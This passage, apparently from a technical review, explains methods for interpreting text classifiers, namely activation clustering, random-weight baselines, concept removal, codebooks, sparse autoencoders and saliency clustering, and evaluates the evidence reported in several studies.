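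Aubakirova and Bansal looked for patterns only in the Wikipedia data. They could have tested their interpretation of each unit by listing its top examples from Stack Exchange. The interpretation fails if a unit's top examples express thanks on one site and mention error messages on the other. The analyst should also compare the activation values, because a unit has top examples in every corpus, even one whose texts barely activate it.

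In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that some neurons are less prone to the illusion. They selected neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia language models whose output weights closely match the embedding of one token, so a high activation makes the model more likely to predict that token. They took each neuron's top 20 prompts from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. Each of the 50 sets of prompts they counted came from at least two of the Pile's sub-collections, and the average was 4.3.

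This variety makes a shared pattern more credible, but Neo and colleagues did not compare separate lists for each sub-collection. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one type of text. Their approach carries over to classifiers, where the weights of a last-layer unit determine which class it supports in every corpus, though the phrases that activate the unit may differ between corpora.

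### Untrained networks

Random directions are a useful comparison for single units but not for k-means. Rotating the activation space turns every unit into a different direction but leaves the distances between texts unchanged, so k-means finds the same clusters unless the analyst standardises the units. A better comparison for clusters is a network with the same architecture and random weights.

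*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found that a dead salmon "responded" to photographs of people. The paper compares pre-trained BERT with copies that have random weights. For each layer, the researchers averaged the token vectors of 1,000 sentences from IMDb reviews and trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict sentiment from the averages. The probe did better than guessing at every layer of the pre-trained model. They repeated this with 100 random copies, and the pre-trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from the copies' results at any layer, although its lead tended to be larger in later layers.

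The probes succeed on random networks because random layers scramble the token vectors without erasing which words are present. Doing better than guessing is therefore too low a standard. BERT may still learn something about sentiment, and a BERT model fine-tuned on sentiment labels would probably beat the random copies easily. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, the middle layers did beat the random copies.

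The same test works for clusters if the analyst can express an interpretation as a number, such as the share of texts in the "gratitude" cluster that contain thanks. For each random network, the analyst repeats the clustering and records the highest such share in any cluster. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks reaches the real network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If several match it, the cluster is not evidence that training caused the network to group thankful requests.

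Sparse autoencoders, a newer method, have the same difficulty. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. A language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to predict where the latent was active in other examples. For the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The descriptions worked no better than chance when each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred.

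This automates asking a second reader to find a cluster's members from its name. A name can therefore pass the test even if the network has learned nothing, as long as each word always gets the same embedding.

Heap and colleagues found some differences between trained models and models with random weights, and they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in the trained ones. The scores differed in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. The latents differed too. With random weights, they tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while in the trained models some latents in the later layers responded to more varied tokens. An analyst can look for the same difference in clusters. A cluster that joins "could you please help?" with "would you mind having a look?" is better evidence of learning than one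 in which every text contains "thanks".

*Position* (2026) also recommends comparing a trained model with its random initialisation, and says that an interpretation should predict when the model will fail. For instance, if a politeness classifier relies on a gratitude unit, it should tend to label "thanks for nothing" as polite.

### Repeated runs and raw words

Besides keeping the best of several k-means runs, an analyst should check how far the runs agree. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which considers every pair of texts and asks whether the two runs put them together. Let a be the number of pairs that are together in the first run, b the number together in the second, c the number together in both, and N the number of all pairs:

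ARI = (c − ab/N) / ((a + b)/2 − ab/N)

The term ab/N is the number of pairs expected to be together in both runs by chance. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If one run divides six texts into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, then N = 15, a = 6, b = 7 and c = 4, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. Without the correction for chance, the score would be the share of pairs on which the runs agree, 10 of 15, or 0.67. That share can be misleading with many clusters, since two random divisions into ten equal clusters agree on about 82% of pairs.

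There is no fixed threshold, but if the index is around 0.3 in most comparisons, a cluster's name describes one run more than it describes the network. The analyst can also leave out a random tenth of the texts each time, or retrain the classifier from a new starting point. A high score shows only that the clusters are reproducible. In the earlier example with four texts, every good run would return the same two tight clusters, even though they had nothing to do with the prediction.

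A general finding can hold even when individual clusters change. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) used hierarchical clustering to group the token vectors of BERT and two similar models. They could not reliably choose the number of clusters using either the silhouette score or a plot of error against the number of clusters, so they repeated the BERT analysis with 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 clusters. The overall patterns stayed the same.

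The adjusted Rand index can also show whether the network adds anything to the words themselves. The analyst represents each text by its word counts or its average input embedding, runs k-means on these vectors, and compares the result with the activation clusters. A score near 1 means that nearly the same groups exist without the network, so there is little reason to credit the network with discovering them. The "Did I say elephant?" cluster might fail this check because the quoted questions share several words.

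The result is likely to depend on the layer. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) found that clusters based on shared letter sequences become steadily less common in higher layers. Even if the clusters matched the raw words perfectly, the classifier could still use the pattern, because a network can rely on a word without changing how the texts group together.

### Clusters that only repeat the labels

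Clusters from a higher layer are less likely to match the raw words, but they may only reproduce the class labels. Training pushes the classes apart in the classifier's last hidden layer, while differences within a class do little to reduce the error. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all the texts of a class end up with nearly the same activations. K-means with k = 2 then returns the two classes, and a larger k divides them by whatever small differences remain. A cluster full of thanks and greetings may therefore reflect only the "polite" label.

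*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions under which neural collapse occurs, including noise-free labels and training that continues long after the network stops making errors. Text classifiers often don't meet these conditions, since fine-tuning is usually short and people disagree about labels such as politeness. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in BERT after standard training on online comments labelled for toxicity or on sentence pairs.

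But clusters can follow the labels without full collapse. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative clusters in the same way. BERT had no such clusters in any layer before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on movie reviews, they appeared in the final layers, and negative clusters dominated the last two. The hate speech models showed the same change, but the sentence-pair models did not, possibly because individual words give little evidence of whether one sentence follows from another.

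The clusters also changed with the task. In BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, more than 80% of the clusters in the final layers matched a part of speech, compared with under 5% in the sentiment version. Some other information still remains near the output. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) describes a layer of a fine-tuned BERT that responded strongly to "cast", "plot" and "director" and whose activations also reflected the sentiment.

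To check for this problem, an analyst can calculate the share of each cluster's texts that have the cluster's most common predicted label. If this share is close to 100% in nearly every cluster, the clusters repeat the labels, at least in part. The analyst should compare each share with that label's share in the whole dataset, since a cluster with 80% patient utterances would only match the dementia data as a whole. The adjusted Rand index is less suitable because it can be low even when no cluster mixes the classes. For example, if k-means divides each of two equal classes into five equal clusters, the index is only about 0.2.

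One remedy is to cluster the texts of each predicted class separately and repeat the stability check. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, showed that differences within a class can be meaningful. They merged the ten classes of an image dataset into five, trained a network until the activations had apparently collapsed, and still recovered the original ten classes by clustering. This may not work for text.

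Another remedy is to use an earlier layer. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, but typically less in earlier ones. Going back one layer may not be enough. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) reports that the later layers of fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models produce representations so similar to each other that many of them can be dropped with little loss of performance. Finding the same clusters in the last three layers therefore only weakly confirms them.

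### Changing the activations

None of these checks establishes that a prediction depends on the pattern. To test that, the analyst has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In the last hidden layer, the analyst can calculate the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose the gratitude unit has an activation of 4 for the request with an 82% probability of being polite, its average activation is 1, and its weight for polite exceeds its weight for impolite by 0.5. Replacing 4 with the average lowers the difference between the logits by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The difference was originally 1.5, so it falls to zero and the probability drops to 50%.

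For a cluster, the analyst can remove the direction that distinguishes it. Let m be the average activation vector of the dataset, and u the direction from m to the cluster's centre, scaled to length 1. Each activation vector h then becomes

h′ = h − ((h − m) · u) u

This gives every text the average value along u and leaves the rest of its activations unchanged. If the edit is made in an earlier layer, the analyst then has to run the remaining layers on h′. Using the average is usually safer than using zero, because zero may be far from anything the later layers received in training.

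Removing any direction may change some predictions, so the analyst should repeat the procedure with random directions or with other units of similar activation. If removing the cluster's direction has no more effect than removing these, the result does not support the claim that the classifier uses what distinguishes the cluster. The analyst can also compare the effect on texts inside and outside the cluster. For example, if two polite clusters have the same average logits, one because of thanks and the other because of greetings, removing the gratitude unit should mainly affect the first.

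A model may use a unit even if removing it has no effect, because another unit may compensate, as "superb" did when only "wonderful" was removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a way to detect such backups. Its example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, but setting one to 1 when the input is 0 does. The equivalent test for a politeness classifier is to take requests without thanks and raise the gratitude unit to its level in requests with thanks.

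Real language models also have such backups. Neo and colleagues removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. Removing a head lowered the probability of its associated token more for prompts in which the head had been active, but the drop was small, perhaps because similar heads compensated. Vijayakumar describes an earlier ablation study in which information about grammar turned out to be spread redundantly over many neurons, especially for complex tasks.

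Durrani and colleagues tested their clusters by putting a word from a negative cluster in front of a sentence that the model had classified as positive, and vice versa. With the five most effective clusters for each class, this reversed 41% to 45% of the BERT sentiment model's predictions. In the ALBERT model for hate speech, adding words from toxic clusters caused up to 91.5% of harmless sentences to be classified as toxic, while adding words from non-toxic clusters never changed a toxic classification to non-toxic. This makes sense if the model relies on slurs, because adding a harmless word does not remove a slur.

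The test shows that these words influence the predictions, but not that the clusters matter as groups. Adding words from neutral clusters would show how many predictions change regardless of which word is added. Adding equally negative words from outside a cluster would show whether cluster membership makes a difference.

Changing the text is also the best way to check a unit's name, which can be wrong even when the unit affects the prediction. A filter can respond to several kinds of phrase, and many people who write "thanks" add an exclamation mark. The analyst can add "thanks" to some requests and an exclamation mark to others, then record the unit's activation and the prediction. If only the exclamation mark raises the activation, the classifier may well use the unit, but the unit does not detect gratitude.

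## Combining clusters and saliency in transformer classifiers

Several methods developed since 2022 combine activation clustering with saliency, mostly for transformers. A saliency heat map can show that a prediction depends on "please", but not which use of the word the network has represented. It could shade "please" equally darkly in "could you please help?" and "some editors are hard to please", where the word has the same input embedding. Activation clustering could put the two uses in different groups, but it doesn't show which words mattered for a particular prediction.

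### From a salient word to its cluster

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT). LACOAT clusters the vectors that a transformer layer computes for individual words and treats each cluster as a latent concept, an idea the model encodes. Because these vectors depend on context, "trump" as a verb and "Trump" as a family name can fall into different clusters.

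LACOAT does the clustering once for each classifier and layer. It runs the training texts through the network, discards words that occur fewer than five times, and keeps up to 20 random occurrences of each remaining word. It also keeps the classification marker of every text. It then groups the vectors for these occurrences and markers into 400 or 600 clusters, depending on the task.

Suppose an analyst has done this for a middle layer of a politeness classifier and wants to explain the label of "could you please help?":

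1. Integrated gradients give each token a share of the total attribution, say 45% for "please", 25% for "could", 15% for "help", 10% for "you" and 5% for the question mark.
2. LACOAT keeps the highest-scoring tokens until they account for half of the total. Here it keeps "please" and "could".
3. A logistic regression, trained on the clustered vectors, assigns each of the two words to a cluster. The cluster for "please" might contain "please" and "kindly" from other requests, but not the verb in "hard to please".
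4. A language model receives the sentence and the members of the cluster, and describes what they have in common.

Combining clusters with saliency adds context to the heat map and connects a cluster to one prediction. It can also show how the representation changes between layers. For a negative film review, Yu and colleagues found that the most salient word in RoBERTa's input layer belonged to a cluster of both positive and negative comparatives and superlatives. In the sixth layer, the corresponding cluster contained mostly negative adjectives and adverbs.

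In the last layer, the saliency step adds nothing to the explanation of a text's label, because the classifier uses only the marker's final vector. The marker therefore gets all the attribution, the cluster consists of whole texts, and LACOAT amounts to activation clustering. Yu and colleagues considered the last layer the most informative and concentrated on it, so their sentiment results are evidence for clustering more than for combining it with saliency.

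These clusters can still help to spot mistakes. One negative sentence that BERT labelled as positive was in a mixed cluster, where one film "manages to charm" and another "never quite lives up to its promise". Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" corrected the prediction and moved the sentence to a cluster of negative opinions. But in the last layer, 78% of BERT's clusters and 95% of RoBERTa's came almost entirely from texts with one label, so they may add little information beyond the prediction.

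Assigning vectors to clusters also introduces error. For BERT's last layer on sentiment, the logistic regression chose the right cluster for only 68% of held-out vectors. The right cluster was among its top five choices 94% of the time, which suggests that many of the errors came from confusing similar clusters.

### The memory cost of hierarchical clustering

LACOAT uses hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion. Every vector starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to J, the within-cluster sum of squares that k-means also minimises. Merging clusters A and B, with n_A and n_B members and centres μ_A and μ_B, adds

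n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

In the earlier example with the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), the first two mergers join the points that are 1 apart and add 0.5 each. Merging the two pairs would add (2 × 2 / 4) × 10² = 100, so an analyst would probably stop at two clusters. The algorithm has no random starting centres, so every run gives the same result, but it can't undo a bad merger.

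The usual implementation stores the distance between every pair of vectors. For 200,000 vectors, that is about 20 billion distances, or 160 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For 500,000 vectors, it is about a terabyte. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that LACOAT used 229 gigabytes at 200,000 tokens and that larger runs failed. At 100,000 tokens, its clustering took about 3.5 hours. K-means handled 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes with 17.5 gigabytes, because it compares each vector only with the cluster centres.

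An ordinary collection of reviews easily exceeds these limits, so LACOAT keeps only 20 occurrences of each word. If a particular use of a common word makes up 1% of its occurrences, there is an 82% chance that the sample won't include it. The analyst would then have no cluster for that use, even if the classifier relied on it.

### Learning a codebook

Yu, Garg and colleagues wanted to avoid this memory cost without accepting what they describe as the less coherent clusters of k-means. Their method, VQLC, learns a codebook, a list of 400 vectors that each stand for one concept. The classifier's own weights stay fixed. An encoder first transforms each token's vector h into a new vector z. The method then replaces z with the nearest code vector e, and a decoder tries to reconstruct h from e alone. Training minimises

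‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards codes that preserve information about the original vectors. The second keeps the encoder's output close to the codes.

Each code's position is a running average of the encoded vectors of the tokens assigned to it. It equals m/n, where n is a running count of those tokens and m is a running sum of their vectors. After every batch, n and m are each updated to 99% of their old value plus 1% of that batch's value. Suppose n = 100 and one coordinate of m is 200, so the code's coordinate is 2.0. If the next batch assigns the code 100 tokens that average 3.0 in that coordinate, n stays at 100, the coordinate of m becomes 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = 201, and the code's coordinate moves to 2.01.

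This is close to k-means. The main difference is the encoder, which can reshape the space before tokens are assigned to codes. VQLC also starts with codes that are far apart and relocates any code that no token has used for 100 steps. Because it processes tokens in batches, it needed only 2.5 gigabytes of memory for 500,000 tokens. Some versions of k-means also work in batches and would probably remove much of this advantage.

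Yu and colleagues compared the three methods on film reviews, toxic comments and news articles. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned for each task, and two language models, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, that classified texts from a prompt. This gives 12 combinations of dataset and model. For each text, they removed the assigned concept from the vector that determines the label and measured how much the confidence of the prediction changed:

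| Method | Average change in confidence | Settings with the largest change | Settings ranked best by language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 0.339 | 7 | 8 |
| K-means | 0.308 | 5 | 1 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.333 | 0 | 3 |

On average, VQLC did only slightly better than hierarchical clustering. About two thirds of the gap between VQLC and k-means comes from a single setting, BERT on news articles, where k-means scored 0.504 and the other two methods scored about 0.75. The choice of starting codes can also affect the score more than the choice of method. For Qwen on news articles, the three methods scored between 0.195 and 0.203, but VQLC with random starting codes scored 0.226.

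The results also give little reason to consider k-means clusters less relevant to predictions than hierarchical ones. K-means had the larger effect in five settings and hierarchical clustering in six, with one tie. The evidence that k-means clusters are less coherent comes mainly from language-model judges, which usually chose the hierarchical clusters.

In one example, a news report said that the US economy had slowed as oil prices rose. VQLC grouped it with news about oil prices, economic output and the treasury market. Hierarchical clustering placed it with reports on jobless claims and factory orders, and k-means placed it in a mix of oil-price and general stock-market news. VQLC's group looks the most specific, although all three would lead a reader to the same label, business.

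VQLC solves the memory problem, but it still has the scaling problem of k-means, because its reconstruction error gives the most weight to the units that vary most, whether or not the classifier depends on them. It also still assigns each token exactly one concept.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* describes an earlier codebook method, CLVQ-VAE, which learns codes that help a decoder reconstruct a later layer from an earlier one, such as layer 12 of BERT from layer 8. It uses two layers because transformers pass much of their information on unchanged, so an analyst who examines each layer separately finds the same features repeatedly.

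### What the removal of a concept measures

Removing a concept is meant to show that the classifier uses it, something neither early technique could show. In the LACOAT study, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues averaged the vectors in the assigned cluster and subtracted this average from the marker's final vector. For RoBERTa, this changed 44% of predictions about sentiment, 46% about toxicity and 9% about pairs of sentences. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed fewer than 1% of predictions in each task.

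The contrast is less impressive than it looks. If a text's vector is close to its cluster's average, subtracting the average removes nearly the whole vector, including what the text shares with all other texts. The classifier may then give almost every text the same default label. With two equally common labels, that would change about half the predictions, which is close to the results for sentiment and toxicity.

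A random vector is also a weak baseline. In 768 dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so it hardly affects the units that determine the label. Subtracting the dataset average would be a better baseline because it would show how much of the effect comes from what all texts share.

The later studies instead project the concept out, as in the earlier formula for removing a cluster's direction, but without first subtracting the dataset average:

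h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Here h is the text's vector and v is the concept's vector, which still includes whatever is common to all texts. Suppose every text has the value 10 in the first unit, and the sign of the second unit determines the label. A mildly positive text has h = (10, 1), and its concept has v = (10, 2). The projection gives h′ ≈ (0.19, −0.96), which changes the label to negative. Subtracting the dataset average, (10, 0), from both vectors before the projection and adding it back afterwards would give (10, 0), which favours neither label.

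Something similar may have happened in the tests of CLVQ-VAE. Removing concepts from RoBERTa's vectors for film reviews reduced accuracy to 5.9%. In a task with two labels, losing all information about sentiment would leave accuracy at about 50%, so the vectors still distinguish positive from negative reviews almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. The removal therefore can't have deleted the sentiment information, although the paper presents the 93% drop as a sign of faithfulness.

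These tests also measured the accuracy of a separate small network that the researchers trained on the vectors, not that of the original classifier. They show that removing the directions affects how well another network can predict the label, which is weaker evidence about what the classifier itself uses. The VQLC study avoids this problem by measuring the model's own output.

CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in five of 12 settings, hierarchical clustering in three, and a codebook for a single layer in two. The researchers also ran a stricter comparison by removing a different code used elsewhere in the data. The assigned code had the larger effect in eight of nine settings. This is better evidence that the particular concept matters than a comparison with random directions.

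### Sparse autoencoders trained with a classifier

Clusters and codebooks put every vector in exactly one group. A news report about a cyberattack on a technology company fits two topics, so k-means has to pick one of them or form a separate group for the combination. A sparse autoencoder can represent both, because it approximates a vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features or latents:

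ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's activation in the text. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) adapts this to classifiers with a method called ClassifSAE. In a language model fine-tuned on news articles, the method found one feature for technology corporations and another for cybersecurity and spam. A report on the cyberattack could activate both.

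ClassifSAE uses one vector per text and lets at most ten features be active in it. It differs from an ordinary sparse autoencoder in two ways. First, a small classifier is trained at the same time to reproduce the language model's labels from a subset of the features, which concentrates the relevant information in that subset. Second, a penalty discourages features from being active in more than about 10% of the texts. The analyst keeps only the classifier's subset of features, which had 20 features in the experiments.

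Le Bail and colleagues tested seven language models on four datasets. They replaced each text's vector with its reconstruction, set one feature to zero, and ran the rest of the language model. They counted how often the label changed among texts in which the feature had been active. They measured coherence by using a separate sentence encoder to compute how similar those texts were. The table gives averages over the four datasets. HI-Concept, an earlier method, trains its concepts specifically to affect predictions.

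| Method | Labels changed, BERT | Labels changed, Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity, BERT | Similarity, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 7.3% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 17.6% | 0.45 | 0.37 |

ClassifSAE had the most coherent features for six of the seven models. The exception was Llama, for which ConceptSHAP, another earlier method, scored slightly higher (0.39), but removing one of ConceptSHAP's features changed only 2.4% of the labels. HI-Concept's features had a larger effect on predictions for every model except Llama. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that users of current methods must choose between influence and interpretability. ClassifSAE trains faster than HI-Concept, taking 14 minutes instead of 84 for Llama on news articles.

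A feature can be important even if removing it has a small effect. When several active features support the same label, as "wonderful" and "superb" did, the others can preserve the label after one is removed, so removing them one at a time is likely to underestimate their influence. The counts also cover only texts in which the feature is active. A feature that is active in 10% of texts and changes the label in 17.6% of those affects fewer than 2% of all texts.

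The similarity measure favors features for topics over features for tone, punctuation or grammar, because a sentence encoder compares overall meaning. Requests about different subjects that all say "thanks" could get a low score even if the feature responds only to thanks. Training the features to reproduce the labels also makes them more likely to follow the labels, a weakness that last-layer clusters already have.

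The VQLC study compared VQLC with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on general text. To make the methods comparable, Yu, Garg and colleagues assigned each token only to its strongest feature and averaged the vectors in each group. For a newer Qwen model on toxic comments, removing one of these averages changed the confidence by 0.09, compared with 0.30 for VQLC. But this conversion turns the features into clusters and discards their main advantage. Directly setting a text's five strongest features to zero changed the confidence by 0.33, slightly more than VQLC did, although it changed the predicted label less often (28% of the time, compared with 57% for VQLC).

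### Clustering the heat maps

The methods described so far group activations and use saliency, if at all, to choose which group to show. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* groups the saliency heat maps instead. This helps analysts notice patterns across a dataset that they could easily miss when reading heat maps one at a time.

The researchers represent each text as a vector with one entry for every item in BERT's vocabulary. The entries for the five tokens with the highest gradient norms contain those norms, and all other entries are zero. They scale every vector to length 1 and run k-means. Two reviews then count as similar if the classifier is sensitive to the same words in both, even if the rest of their text differs.

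They applied this to 2,500 film reviews from the IMDB dataset that BERT had classified as negative, and set the number of clusters to five. In four clusters, the most salient words were expected ones such as "terrible", "worst" and "boring". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviews contained ratings such as "3 out of 10", which reveal the label. At least 12% of the reviews in the dataset have such a rating.

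The researchers searched the 2,500 reviews for ratings and found them in 245. The fifth cluster contained half of these reviews, and they made up 98% of the cluster. Most of the other half had at most one digit among their five most salient tokens, so BERT may have relied on other words in those reviews, or the gradient may not have highlighted the rating.

Clustering the marker's final vectors did not reveal the pattern. In the best cluster, only 12% of the reviews had ratings, barely more than the 10% in the whole sample. By the last layer, a review with "3 out of 10" and a review with "terrible" may both be represented simply as negative. Yet in a preliminary test with planted pairs of words, clustering either the final vectors or the heat maps had separated the planted examples perfectly. A method that finds an artificial shortcut therefore may not find a natural one.

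The study also tested whether a classifier for toxic comments used the words that were most salient across the data. Inserting one of these words into harmless comments raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 41 percentage points on average. Words chosen for their statistical association with the toxic label raised it by 31 points. Masking the salient words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34 points, compared with 22 for the statistically chosen words.

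The same vectors can help explain a single odd prediction. BERT labelled the harmless comment "fine with me . ck" as toxic. The training comments with the most similar heat maps contained swear words that users had broken up with spaces or punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate token. This suggests why BERT associated the token with toxicity.

Good clusters require good saliency scores. The method did poorly at finding the ratings when it used integrated gradients, which fits the planted-shortcut results for BERT. The vectors also ignore word order, so "not good but funny" and "good but not funny" would get the same vector if their words had the same scores. The method would not detect a cue that depends on length or position.

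### Who names the concepts

Clusters of heat maps are fairly easy to name because they come with a list of salient words. To name clusters of activations, someone usually has to read the examples, as in the early studies. With hundreds of clusters per layer, researchers have begun to use language models for this.

In the LACOAT study, four annotators assessed explanations of 50 predictions. The cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, but ChatGPT's description of the cluster helped in only 17. The description was useful for 16 of the 28 correct predictions and only one of the 22 wrong ones. For wrong predictions, ChatGPT mostly replied that it saw no relation between the sentence and the cluster, which may be an accurate warning but doesn't explain the error.

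Yu, Dalvi and colleagues left the predicted label out of the prompt because, when they included it, ChatGPT described a relation between the sentence, the cluster and the label even if the label was wrong. A language model given the prediction can therefore produce a convincing explanation for a wrong prediction.

Leaving out context causes different errors. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method with k-means to models of program code. Students with programming experience labelled 500 clusters, and the researchers also had GPT-4o label clusters. Early prompts listed only the tokens, and GPT-4o called "<" an opening bracket in a cluster where the symbol restricted a data type. Adding example code and clarifications made the labels more reliable. The researchers later used a fixed set of 43 labels, and 21 clusters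 were labelled "Unclear Behavioral Role". Allowing such an answer is useful because a model required to name a group of texts will produce a name for any group.

Researchers also use language models to judge which method finds the best concepts. To check the judges' reliability, both codebook studies report Kendall's W, which is 1 if all judges rank the methods in the same order and averages 1 divided by the number of judges if they rank at random. In the CLVQ-VAE study, four judges scored 0.90 for toxic comments, but only 0.48 for film reviews and 0.23 for news articles, compared with about 0.25 for random rankings. In the VQLC study, three judges scored between 0.62 and 0.80 in most settings, but 0.30 for LLaMA on news articles, compared with about 0.33 for random rankings. This setting was also the only one in which the judges preferred k-means.

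Even strong agreement among judges doesn't establish that a concept explains the prediction. The prompt in the VQLC study told the judges to prefer concepts that match the specific topic or event in the text. They would therefore prefer a cluster about oil prices for a report on oil prices, whether or not the classifier distinguishes oil from other business news. The judges' choices measure plausibility, and models from different companies may agree because they favor similar kinds of explanation. Le Bail and colleagues avoided language-model judges because the verdicts depend on the prompt's wording.

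In the CLVQ-VAE study, people also guessed the classifier's label for a film review from a word cloud of the assigned concept, without seeing the review. They were correct 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with hierarchical clustering, compared with about 50% by chance. This test is more objective than asking which explanation looks best, and it included reviews the classifier had misclassified. However, it used only 19 reviews, and a concept can score well just by revealing the label. For example, a concept made up of every positive word in the dataset would score very well but would not help an analyst understand why the classifier labelled a particular review positive.
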